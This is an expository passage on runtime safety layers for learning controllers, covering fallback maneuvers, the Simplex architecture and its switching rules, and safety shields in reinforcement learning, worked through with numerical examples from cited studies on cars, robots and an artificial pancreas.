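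Smith has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard in the definition. He says a system that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't is arguably level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, which must handle its own fallback.

A new UN regulation uses the weaker term *mitigated risk condition*. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum approved the regulation on June 24, 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying agreement on July 30, and the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

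The new rules leave the choice of fallback largely to the manufacturer. Under proposed guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the requirements determine when a car needs a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, but it could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out in April that the draft did not define an unsafe place or require a report when a car reached this condition in one, so a car could meet the definition of the condition while blocking an ambulance.

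### One maneuver, several or a learned one

A single fixed maneuver is the easiest fallback to verify. The F-16's ground-collision system always rolls level and pulls up, and Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots liked it partly because it matched their training. Simple maneuvers also suit older aircraft with little computing power.

The disadvantage of relying on one maneuver is that it works from fewer states. At d = 8 and v = 5, the car can't stop before the wall. But if it could swerve onto a clear road to one side within 6 units, a layer that could swerve as well as brake would classify this state as safe. With several maneuvers available, the layer can also intervene later, when the last workable maneuver is about to become impossible. One system for avoiding collisions between aircraft evaluates nine maneuvers, and experimental systems for avoiding ground collisions in small drones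 and cargo aircraft evaluate three or more.

A menu needs a rule for choosing from it, and that rule can be wrong. Cruise had this menu for malfunctions:

| Level | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Continues until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that puts normal driving or the fallback at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
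| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

This is a sensible ranking of what the car can still do, but the best maneuver also depends on what is around it. Suppose stopping in a lane causes a serious accident once in 2,000 uses, and pulling over causes one once in 10,000. Pulling over is better after an ordinary fault. But if it always causes serious harm when someone is under the car, it is the worse choice when the chance that someone is there exceeds about 1 in 2,500. That chance is far lower after a motor fault, and far higher after a collision with a pedestrian the sensors can no longer detect. Standards offer limited help with this choice. iTeh's *ISO 23793-1:2024* (2024) describes a standard that covers stopping in a lane, stopping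 on the shoulder and changing from one to the other, but not how to detect that a car needs to stop.

Learning could produce fallbacks that no engineer thought of. In *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022) train several driving policies for the same task and penalize each one for resembling those before it. The penalty is α/(D + δ), where D is the distance between the new policy's path and an earlier policy's path, α sets the size of the penalty and δ keeps it finite when the paths are identical. With α = 1 and δ = 0.1, the penalty is 10 points for copying an earlier path and 0.5 for a path at a distance of 1.9. In their simulated left turn, a car can speed up and pass in front of oncoming traffic, or slow down and go through a gap.

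The aim is for at least one of the policies to still work if conditions change. The method finds usable alternatives that ordinary training misses, and it needs no model of the road. But a policy qualifies by reaching its goal or by scoring well enough on average, and neither proves that it is safe in the state where the safety layer needs it. Two very different paths may also both be dangerous.

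*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses learning more cautiously, to choose among actions that have already passed a safety check. A fixed fallback ignores how an override affects the agent's later performance, and may leave a robot stuck before it reaches its goal. The paper's safety layer looks several steps ahead, and if the agent's plan would become unsafe, it simulates safe alternatives and picks the one with the best predicted reward. In small grid worlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path. The method still assumes a safe fallback controller is available, so it reduces the performance lost to an override but doesn't make the fallback safer.

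A learned maneuver could still be useful alongside a fixed one. The layer could simulate the learned maneuver and use it only if the simulated path breaks no safety rule and ends in the backup set. The simulation has to be accurate, but engineers would not have to verify the network that proposed the maneuver. If the learned maneuver failed the test, the layer would use the fixed one, so it would have to start the test early enough for the fixed one to still work.

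## Switching to a trusted controller

A fallback only helps if it takes over while it can still keep the system safe. The standard design for this switch is the *Simplex architecture*, in which a decision module sends either the agent's commands or the fallback's to the motors.

Engineers first used Simplex for software upgrades. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to introduce new control software on a running system, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. A learning agent needs this protection all the time because every learning update is in effect an untested upgrade.

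### How the switch works

In Sha's sorting example, a slow program that has been proven correct backs up a fast one that has not. A small verified component stops the fast program from doing anything except reordering the list. Otherwise, the fast program could replace the list with 1, 2, 3 and still pass the check that the output is in order.

With this protection, the output is correct no matter what does the sorting, even a person. Sorting also takes at most the time limit plus one run of the slow program. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

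For a machine in motion, the decision module works through the same loop at every check:

1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The module predicts the state that the command would lead to by the next check.
3. It checks whether the fallback could keep the system safe from that state.
4. If so, the command goes to the motors. If not, the fallback takes over immediately.

Suppose the module checks the car every half second, and the agent always proposes full throttle:

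| Time | Current state | Predicted state | 2d against v² | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | d = 8, v = 3 | d = 6.375, v = 3.5 | 12.75 against 12.25 | Pass |
| 0.5 s | d = 6.375, v = 3.5 | d = 4.5, v = 4 | 9 against 16 | Switch to braking |

Braking at the second check stops the car 0.25 units from the wall. If it braked half a second later, it would need 8 units to stop and have only 4.5.

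The logic can't be relied on if the agent can interfere with it. Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the module or the fallback, that the fallback always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have agreed to consider.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe a system that can switch from a neural network to a trusted fallback controller. They divide one computer chip into two isolated virtual machines. One runs the network. The other runs the monitor and the fallback controller, and only this one can command the motors. In their first test, balancing a pendulum, the monitor also checks for late outputs from the network. The slowest round trip took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control cycle.

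Nesti and colleagues' second test used a small rover in a corridor. They simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, and the rover's safety software reduced them whenever the rover came too close to a wall. The rover finished the course. They acknowledge that this might not count as a proper cyberattack, but it shows that the limits held when the network's output was wrong.

### Allowing for the time between checks

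The module in the car example knew the agent's next command. If it can't see the command, or if the agent can change it between checks, the module has to assume the worst. For the car, that is full throttle until the next check, T seconds away. In that time the speed rises to v + T and the distance falls to d − vT − T²/2. The car must still be able to stop from there, so the stopping test becomes

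2(d − vT − T²/2) ≥ (v + T)²,

which simplifies to

v ≤ √(2d + 2T²) − 2T.

At d = 8 with continuous checks (T = 0), the limit is 4, as before. It falls to 3.80 with ten checks a second, √16.5 − 1 (about 3.06) with two, and 2.24 with one. For short delays, the limit falls by about 2T, half because the car may gain speed before the next check and half because it travels farther along the road in that time.

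A module that ignored the delay would intervene too late. At d = 8 and v = 3.9, the car's speed is below the limit of 4, so the module would not intervene. After half a second of full throttle, the car could no longer stop before the wall and would hit it at a speed of about 2.7.

Allowing for the delay causes over-intervention instead. Suppose the car is at d = 8 and v = 3.4, and the agent is about to coast. Coasting for half a second is safe at any speed up to about 3.53, but the module brakes anyway because the agent might have accelerated. It could avoid this if it received the agent's command and the command were guaranteed not to change before the next check.

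T has to cover the whole delay until the fallback takes effect, including the time for calculations and for the brakes to respond. If the brakes need an extra half second, T is 1 and the limit is 2.24, even though the module still checks twice a second.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to build in this allowance. Engineers can shrink the safe set by the most the state could change in one step, simulate the proposed command for one step, or calculate every state the system could reach in one step. Shrinking the set needs the least computing while the system runs, but it treats every command as the worst possible one.

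In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) shrank the safe set for a delivery robot. The robot's top speed is 1 meter per second, so it can move at most 5 centimeters in one control period, and their layer switches 5 centimeters early. Nesti and colleagues made no such allowance for their pendulum, because computing time was short and their estimate of the safe set was already much smaller than the real one. This never caused a failure in their experiments, but they advise other designers to make one.

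### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, an agent that proposed an unsafe command stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. This latched switch makes sense if the disabled controller is broken, but a learning agent's next proposal may be good, and the alarm may have been false. With the 0.1 percent false-alarm rate from the earlier example, a latched layer would disable even a harmless agent after about 1,000 decisions on average.

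An unlatched switch returns control to the agent as soon as its proposals pass the check again. This can cause *chattering*, rapid switching back and forth. Suppose a car must stay at or below a speed of 4, the module checks every half second, and the agent always proposes full throttle. At a speed of 3.6, full throttle would take the car to 4.1, so the fallback brakes to 3.1. Full throttle is now acceptable and takes the car back to 3.6, where the fallback brakes again. Control switches every half second for as long as the agent keeps proposing full throttle.

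The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, setting a stricter condition for returning control to the agent than for letting the agent keep it. If the car must slow below 2 before the agent regains control, the fallback brakes from 3.6 to 1.6, and the agent then has two seconds before the next override. Control now switches every two seconds, but the average speed falls from 3.35 to 2.6.

Nesti and colleagues use hysteresis for their pendulum. They calculate an index that is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated safe set. The fallback takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls to 0.1. Their rover also has a latched stop. If an obstacle is too close, the rover halts, and the network can't drive again until a person acknowledges the stop.

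Phan and colleagues' simulated rover switches controllers based on its distance from obstacles. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 meters, and the agent regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 meters away. They also describe a more selective rule, which simulates the agent for several steps and returns control if it wouldn't trigger another override in that time. An agent about to turn away from an obstacle could then regain control while still close to it.

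They argue that the choice of return rule doesn't affect safety. This is true if every command still has to pass an exact check, because switching then can't take the system out of the safe set. Jäger and colleagues are concerned with stability instead. Two controllers that each steady a robot on their own can make it unstable when they alternate, so it might swing from side to side without settling on its path. To prevent this, Jäger and colleagues require the fallback to stay in control for a minimum time. They set it at 12.45 seconds, the longest their fallback took to settle in simulations.

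### Retraining the agent during an override

An agent that gets control back unchanged may repeat the mistake that triggered the override. Neural Simplex, a design by Phan and colleagues, retrains the agent, a neural network, during the override. While the fallback controller drives, the agent keeps proposing commands, which are not sent to the motors. A simulation predicts where each command would have led after one step, and the learning algorithm heavily penalizes the agent if the command would have triggered an override.

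Phan and colleagues tested this with a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456, and the network received about 71,000 updates during those overrides. They then ran the original and retrained networks without the safety layer from the same 1,000 starting points. The original network produced an unsafe command in 100 runs and the retrained one in 8. With the retrained network, the rover reached the target in 970 runs, up from 865.

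Continuing the original training for 3 million more samples helped less than these 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues suggest that retraining during use can be so efficient because it concentrates on situations the system encounters. But the obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the results don't show how much the retraining would help on a new course.

The other test used an artificial pancreas, which measures blood glucose and delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin is dangerous, and this device can't reverse an excessive dose. The fallback can only switch off the pump, so it has to act before glucose gets too low. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. It triggered an override in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the next 9,600. Without the safety layer, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all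 1,000 test runs, and the retrained network did so in none.

The safety guarantee comes from the switch and doesn't depend on the retraining. It requires a certified fallback and decision module, a correct model, and full knowledge of the system's state. For the rover, it also requires that no obstacle protrudes more than a centimeter into the gap between two neighboring sensor beams. For the artificial pancreas, the guarantee covers only low glucose. High glucose is also harmful, and a long override could cause it because the pump is switched off.

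### Checking the fallback's plan instead of the fallback

Requiring a fallback controller to be verified in advance rules out many good controllers because they are too complex to verify. Black-Box Simplex, the design in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), removes this requirement by checking the fallback's plans while the system runs.

At each step, the fallback controller generates a sequence of commands to follow the agent's next one. The decision module simulates the agent's command followed by this sequence. If the whole path is safe and ends in a state where the system can remain safe, the module allows the agent's command and stores the sequence. Otherwise, it rejects both the command and the new sequence and starts carrying out the sequence it stored earlier, which has already passed this test.

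For example, suppose the car is at d = 8 and v = 3 with a stored plan to brake for three seconds. The agent proposes to coast for a second, which would take the car to d = 5. The fallback controller proposes three seconds of braking from there, which would stop the car at d = 0.5. The module allows the coasting and stores the new plan. A second later the agent proposes to coast again, which would leave the car at d = 2, too close to stop in time. Every plan that begins with coasting now fails, so the module runs the stored plan and the car stops safely.

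Suppose the fallback controller had malfunctioned at the first step and proposed accelerating. The module would have rejected the path and braked using the older plan, even though coasting was safe. A bad fallback controller therefore makes the module override the agent unnecessarily, but it can't cause a crash. If the controller always finds a valid plan when the agent's command leaves one available, these unnecessary overrides never happen.

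The guarantee requires a valid plan at the start, a simulation that covers everything the real system might do, and enough time to finish each check. The paper applies the design to groups of robots and groups of F-16 aircraft. Neural networks controlled the F-16s and sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the system still prevented collisions.

A stored plan may not help if the brakes weaken after the plan is checked. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that ordinary Simplex may fail in the same way, because a physical fault can change how the system responds, and the fallback was designed for how it responded before the fault.

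### Predicting every position a car could reach

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, built a Simplex layer for one-tenth-scale racing cars. Twenty times a second, the layer calculates a series of boxes that contain every position the car could reach in the next second if the agent's proposed command stayed the same. It calculates similar boxes for the other cars, assuming they keep their speed and direction. If the car's boxes touch a wall, an obstacle or another car's boxes, the fallback takes over. The agent gets control back after 30 safe control periods (1.5 seconds).

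The calculation has about 25 milliseconds to finish. It starts with coarse boxes, which may touch an obstacle that the car would miss. While time remains, it repeats with shorter time steps, which removes some of these false alarms. On the car's own computer, fewer than 2 percent of the calculations finished late.

Musau and colleagues tested three controllers in simulation. One followed the center of the track, one steered toward the widest gap, and one was a neural network that had learned from camera images to imitate a path follower. Each drove in 12 settings with different speeds, obstacles and numbers of cars, with five one-minute runs per setting:

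| Controller | Runs with a collision, no layer | Runs with a collision, with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

The layer reduced total collisions from 81 to 22, but it made the gap follower worse. With the layer on, that controller collided ten times, all at its lowest speed with fewer cars on the track, where it had no collisions without the layer. Musau and colleagues don't explain this result. Their fallback was the same gap follower limited to 0.3 meters per second, so it may have obstructed the other cars, which drove at 0.5.

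They didn't verify this fallback, and the layer never checked whether it would succeed, only whether the agent's own command would lead to a collision within one second. They chose one second partly because the car can stop in that time, so the test is a reasonable substitute for Sha's when the obstacle is a wall. It is much weaker for other cars, because one that swerves unexpectedly can leave no way to avoid a crash.

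Looking further ahead eliminated the collisions in later experiments, but the fallback then drove much more of the time. Greater uncertainty also makes the fallback drive more, because it enlarges the boxes. When the layer treated its model of the car as exact and was given the car's position, the neural network drove 80 percent of the time. When the layer allowed for a 45 percent error in the model's parameters, the network's share fell to 38 percent. When it also had to estimate the car's position from sensor data, the share was below 2 percent.

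### When the layer leaves the agent little to do

Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot shows the same cost in ordinary operation. It has to stay within 1 meter of its planned path on a sidewalk 2 meters wide. The fallback is a standard path-tracking method limited to half the robot's top speed. To find out where it works, they simulated it from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, about 1.2 million simulations in all. They then tested a fully trained agent and one whose training they had cut short. These are the results on a simulated track with square corners:

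| Controller | Farthest from path (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Trained agent with Simplex | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Undertrained agent alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Undertrained agent with Simplex | 0.936 | 0.500 |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |

In Jäger and colleagues' test, the layer kept both agents within the limit. But with the layer in place, the trained agent was hardly faster than the fallback alone and strayed farther from the path, so the fallback would have done almost as well by itself on this track.

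Much of the problem is probably that the agent must wait at least 12.45 seconds to get control back. At the fallback's speed, the robot covers about 6 meters in that time, and the straight sections are only 7.5 or 10 meters long, so the agent may have had little time in control between corners. On a gently curving track, where the layer hardly needed to intervene, the trained agent with Simplex averaged 0.543 meters per second, compared with 0.498 for the fallback alone.

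The layer was also less cautious than its designers intended. From more than a million simulations, they predicted that the robot would stay within 0.681 meters of the path after a switch, but it reached 0.936 meters in the undertrained agent's run. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the sharp corners, which created situations that the random paths had not included.

### Checking the mission as well as the road

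An agent can drive without hitting anything and still fail at its task, for instance by missing a required stop or running out of fuel. A Simplex layer can prevent such failures only if its monitor has the information to detect them.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime safety layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind today's chatbots. These models would help interpret the scene and suggest what to do, but wouldn't control the machine directly. The software would also have to explicitly describe the objects around the machine, their positions and the rules that apply. A monitor could then check requirements such as completing a mission, which would be hard to check from camera pixels.

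Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested a monitor of this kind in a highway simulator. Each mission had checkpoints to reach, areas to avoid and a limited budget of fuel. They inserted faults into the high-level commands, so that a car might skip a checkpoint while driving perfectly safely. Their monitor simulates each command several steps ahead and rejects it if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission. They compared it with other monitors over 108 runs each:

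| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Average overrides per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The monitor that checked only the current state detected many faults and intervened constantly, but didn't save any more missions, mostly because it acted too late. Looking one or two steps ahead also wasn't enough, with success rates of 52 and 54 percent. Looking four steps ahead raised the rate to 72 percent, and looking further made almost no difference. In runs without faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8 percent of acceptable commands.

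Tsai and Hariri also had a neural network issue the commands in a smaller test of 36 runs per method. The network completed 28 percent of missions alone, 25 percent with a layer that checked only driving safety, and 75 percent with the mission monitor. The similar result with a different controller suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its commands.

The fallback limited what the monitor could achieve. In the main test, 30 missions failed with the monitor in use, and in every one the fallback had taken over but didn't prevent the failure. In 24 of them the car also broke a driving-safety rule, often in dense traffic. The fallback kept to its lane and slowed down, which is sensible when a collision is the only concern but can't return the car to a missed checkpoint. A fallback that could rescue a mission would have to plan a new route, which would be much harder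 to verify than braking.

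## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A *shield* blocks individual actions that are unsafe. Using only a safety rule and a model of how the agent's surroundings can behave, a program works out which actions are safe in each state. The program also finds the fallback, which engineers have to design in advance for a Simplex layer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted this method to learning agents.

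### From a rule to a list of safe actions

Engineers first write the rule in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Its symbols include G for "always" and X for "at the next step". In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-liter hot-water tank. G(level > 0) and G(level < 100) mean that the tank must never run dry or overflow. Another rule protects the valve from wear:

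G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

Each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three one-second steps, including the step at which it changes.

Next, engineers write the model, which must cover everything the real tank might do. Each second, between 0 and 1 liters flow out, and between 1 and 2 liters flow in if the valve is open. The model leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent is trying to reduce, because the rule doesn't depend on it.

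A program then turns the rule and the model into a game. The controller picks actions, the environment picks any outcome the model allows, and the controller loses if the rule is ever broken. The *winning region*, which is the safe set for this model, contains every state from which the controller can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, the program starts with all the states that break no rule and removes any state where every action might lead outside the remaining set. It repeats this until no more states can be removed. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in the winning region.

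The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield never lets the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 liters. That could raise the level from 93 liters to 99, which is acceptable, or from 94 to 100, which is not.

A smaller example can be solved by hand. A robot moves along a row of six squares, numbered 0 to 5, with a pit at square 0. It can move left, stay or move right. On squares 1 and 2, which are icy, the robot may slide one square left whatever it tries to do.

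1. The program starts with squares 1 to 5, since only square 0 breaks the rule.
2. It removes square 1, where any action might end in the pit.
3. It removes square 2, where any action might end in square 1.
4. It keeps square 3, which isn't icy, so the robot can safely stay there.

The winning region is squares 3, 4 and 5, and the only action the shield has to block is moving left from square 3.

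Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield never breaks the rule, provided the model is correct. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

A shield can fail if its model rules out events that can happen. The game counts any event the model rules out as a win for the controller, so the program doesn't plan for such events. If a leak then drains the tank faster than the model allows, a shield built exactly this way no longer blocks any action. Engineers would do better to treat such an event as an alarm and switch to a separate fallback.

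### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) calls the first a *pre-shield* and the second a *post-shield*. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, so the learning algorithm must handle a list that changes at every step. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is forbidden. It works with any agent, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

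A post-shield also needs a way to pick the replacement action. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the allowed action that the agent rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. If the robot on square 3 ranks left first, right second and staying third, it moves right because left is unsafe. The choice of replacement also affects what the agent learns.

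### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four kinds of problem: robots on two small grids, a simulated car, the tank, and the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*. Computing the shields for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less.

On the grids, a robot had to visit colored regions in order without hitting a wall. One grid also had bombs, where the robot could stay for at most two steps in a row, and the other had a moving opponent. Only robots without a shield ended up with negative scores. On the grid with the opponent, the only version that found the best path ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty when the shield rejected one.

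The car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, and with one it never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent's score was about the same as without the shield.

These problems were small, and the model was exact for the grids. Pranger and Könighofer's software has to list every state of the model, which restricts it to small models. Engineers can reduce the number of states by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, but this takes skill.

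### Allowing a small risk

The shields described so far, which researchers call *classical*, treat every possible outcome as if it were certain. Suppose the robot slides on only 1 percent of its steps on the ice. If it enters square 2 and then heads straight back, its chance of reaching the pit is about 1 in 10,000. A classical shield still blocks it from entering square 2, so the robot could never use a charging station there. If every action carries some risk, as on a real road, the winning region is empty and the shield finds no action it can allow as safe.

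A *probabilistic shield* uses the probabilities of the outcomes to calculate the risk of each action. Pranger and Könighofer define this risk as the chance that the agent will eventually break the rule if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold. If every action is too risky, it allows only the least risky ones. With a threshold of 0.001, the robot could reach its charging station.

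Pranger and Könighofer tried thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on a grid where an agent could slip into lava. The shielded agents fell in only a few times during training. The unshielded agent learned to score reasonably well but kept falling in throughout.

Like the cost threshold, this one applies to each action separately, so the total risk can exceed it even on a single trip. Suppose a robot has to cross three roads with a total accident risk of at most 20 percent. At each of the first two roads, it can cross directly, with a 10 percent risk of an accident, or use a footbridge, with no risk. The third road has no bridge, so the robot has to take the 10 percent risk.

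| First road | Second road | Total chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Bridge | 10% |
| Direct | Bridge | 19% |
| Bridge | Direct | 19% |
| Direct | Direct | 27.1% |

At the first road, a shield with a threshold of 20 percent calculates a 19 percent risk for crossing directly, because it assumes that the robot will use the next bridge. It allows the crossing. If the robot gets across, the shield calculates 19 percent again at the second road and allows that crossing too. The total risk is then 27.1 percent.

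Another version of the test blocks an action if the ratio of its risk to the safest action's risk is too high. If the safest action has no risk, this version blocks every action that has any, just like a classical shield.

A shield can also miss risks that lie further ahead than it looks. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that chose between two roads and then followed its choice for 100 steps. One road was safe. The other gave a higher reward, but the agent could slip into danger at any step. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road, and 40.1 percent of its trips were unsafe. When the shield looked ahead at least 100 steps, the agent took the safe road and had no unsafe trips, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

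### Why no shield can do everything

Ideally, a shield would keep every agent's total risk within the limit and never interfere with an agent that was already within it. A classical shield achieves both when the limit is zero. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield achieves both.

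The proof uses a model with five states. In a concrete version, a delivery robot is sent to a northern or southern district with equal probability. In each district, it can take a safe route or a reckless one that always ends in an accident. The five states are the start, the two districts, an accident and a successful delivery. The limit on the probability of an accident is 50 percent.

- Robot N is reckless only in the north, so its risk is 50 percent.
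- Robot S is reckless only in the south, so its risk is also 50 percent.
- Robot B is reckless in both districts, so its risk is 100 percent.

Suppose a robot in the north proposes the reckless route. The shield can't distinguish N from B, because both have behaved identically so far. N is within the limit, so a shield that never interferes with safe robots must allow the route. In the south it can't distinguish S from B, so it must allow the reckless route there too. B then always has an accident, so any shield that stops B must interfere with N or S.

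The same argument applies to other limits if the model is adjusted. For a limit of 10 percent, suppose only one robot in five is sent to either district and the rest stay safely at the depot. N and S then each have a risk of 10 percent, and B has a risk of 20 percent.

The limit applies to everything that might happen on a trip, but the shield observes only what does happen. Remembering the past helps with the three roads, where both risks lie on the same route, but not here, because no robot visits both districts on one trip. Some models do have an ideal shield. If the south had no reckless route, for example, the shield could allow everything.

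### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues' *optimistic shield* assumes that the robot would have behaved as safely as possible on the routes it didn't take, and their *pessimistic shield* assumes that it would have behaved as dangerously as possible.

In the three-road example, the lowest possible risk is 10 percent and the highest is 27.1 percent. Suppose the robot proposes to toss a fair coin at the first road to decide whether to cross directly or use the bridge.

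The optimistic shield starts with the lowest possible risk, 0.10, which leaves room for 0.10 of added risk before the total reaches 0.20. If the robot behaves safely after the coin toss, its risk is the average of 0.19 and 0.10, which is 0.145. The toss therefore adds 0.045, and the shield allows it.

The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk, 0.271, and must guarantee a reduction of at least 0.071. If the robot behaves as dangerously as possible after the toss, its risk is the average of 0.271 and 0.19, which is 0.2305. That is a reduction of only 0.0405, so the shield blocks the toss and sends the robot over the bridge. Using the bridge lowers the highest possible risk to 0.19, so the robot may then cross the second road directly.

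The optimistic shield can let the total exceed the limit. Suppose the robot tosses the coin at the first road and always crosses the second one directly. At the second road, the shield multiplies the added risk of 0.09 by the chance of having arrived by that route, which gives 0.0405 if the robot crossed the first road directly and 0.045 if it used the bridge. With the 0.045 already counted, the total is 0.0855 or 0.09, both below 0.10, so the shield never intervenes. But the robot's overall risk is 23.05 percent. On each route, the shield counted only that route's share of the added risk at the second road.

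The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe agent, and the pessimistic shield always keeps the total within the limit. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, however, the pessimistic shield was too conservative, and the optimistic one had no advantage over an ordinary threshold.

### Making a safe shield more permissive

In the delivery example, the pessimistic shield forbids both reckless routes, although it could safely allow either one alone. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if it can't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. One saturated shield allows the reckless route only in the north, and another allows it only in the south. A third allows a robot to take it up to half the time in each.

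Heck and colleagues build such shields gradually from a log of what an agent tried to do. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. For each choice in the log, they calculate the highest total risk that any agent could reach if the shield allowed that choice too. If that risk is within the limit, they add the choice to the shield. The order matters, because if the log begins with a risky trip north, the shield accepts that route and must then reject the southern one.

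The shield can also be built while the agent is working, by updating it after each trip. It blocks a new risky choice the first time, but may allow it on later trips. Updating the shield during a trip would be unsafe. Whether chance sent robot B north or south, the updated shield would permit the reckless route there. Each updated shield would be safe by itself, but robot B would have an accident every time.

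Heck and colleagues tested the shields on three grid worlds and a power-management problem. These are the results for agents trained to maximize reward without regard to safety, on a drone delivery task with a 20 percent limit and on power management with a 5 percent limit:

| Shield | Drone: chance of a bad outcome | Drone: actions allowed | Power: chance of a bad outcome | Power: actions allowed |
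|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% | 21% | 0% | 77% |
| Threshold for each action | 24.0% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Built while working | 16.0% | 54% | 4.7% | 84% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 66% | 5.0% | 85% |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 5.4% | 24% | 4.4% | 84% |

The threshold shield blocked nothing in either task, so the agents were as dangerous as with no shield. The shield built from a log kept risk almost exactly at the permitted level, and on the drone task it allowed three times as many actions as the classical shield. Ignoring the history made the results much worse on the drone task but barely affected them in power management.

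The new shields weren't always better. When a drone chose its actions at random, the threshold shield kept the risk to 5.2 percent and allowed 84 percent of actions, while the shield built from a log allowed only 72 percent. The log probably helped little because a random agent seldom repeats the same history. The threshold shield stayed within the limit here, but it wasn't guaranteed to.

The shields needed modest computing resources. They handled at least 700 checks a second, even on a model with 87,000 states, and used less than 500 megabytes of memory. In most cases, 40,000 steps of experience were enough to make a shield nearly as permissive as it would become.

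### Asking the agent to divide its risk

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, its shield accepts every safe policy and no unsafe one. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the shield gets more information from the agent.

With each action, the agent sets a limit on the risk it will allow itself in each possible next state. The average of these limits, weighted by how likely each state is, can't exceed the agent's remaining budget. In the delivery example, every robot starts with a budget of 50 percent. Before being sent anywhere, N assigns 100 percent to the north and nothing to the south, and S does the opposite. B would need 100 percent for both, which exceeds its budget on average, so the shield rejects that assignment.

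The disadvantage is that the shield no longer works with an agent that only proposes actions. The agent also has to divide its risk, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did with a rule of thumb in their experiments.

### When the probabilities are unknown

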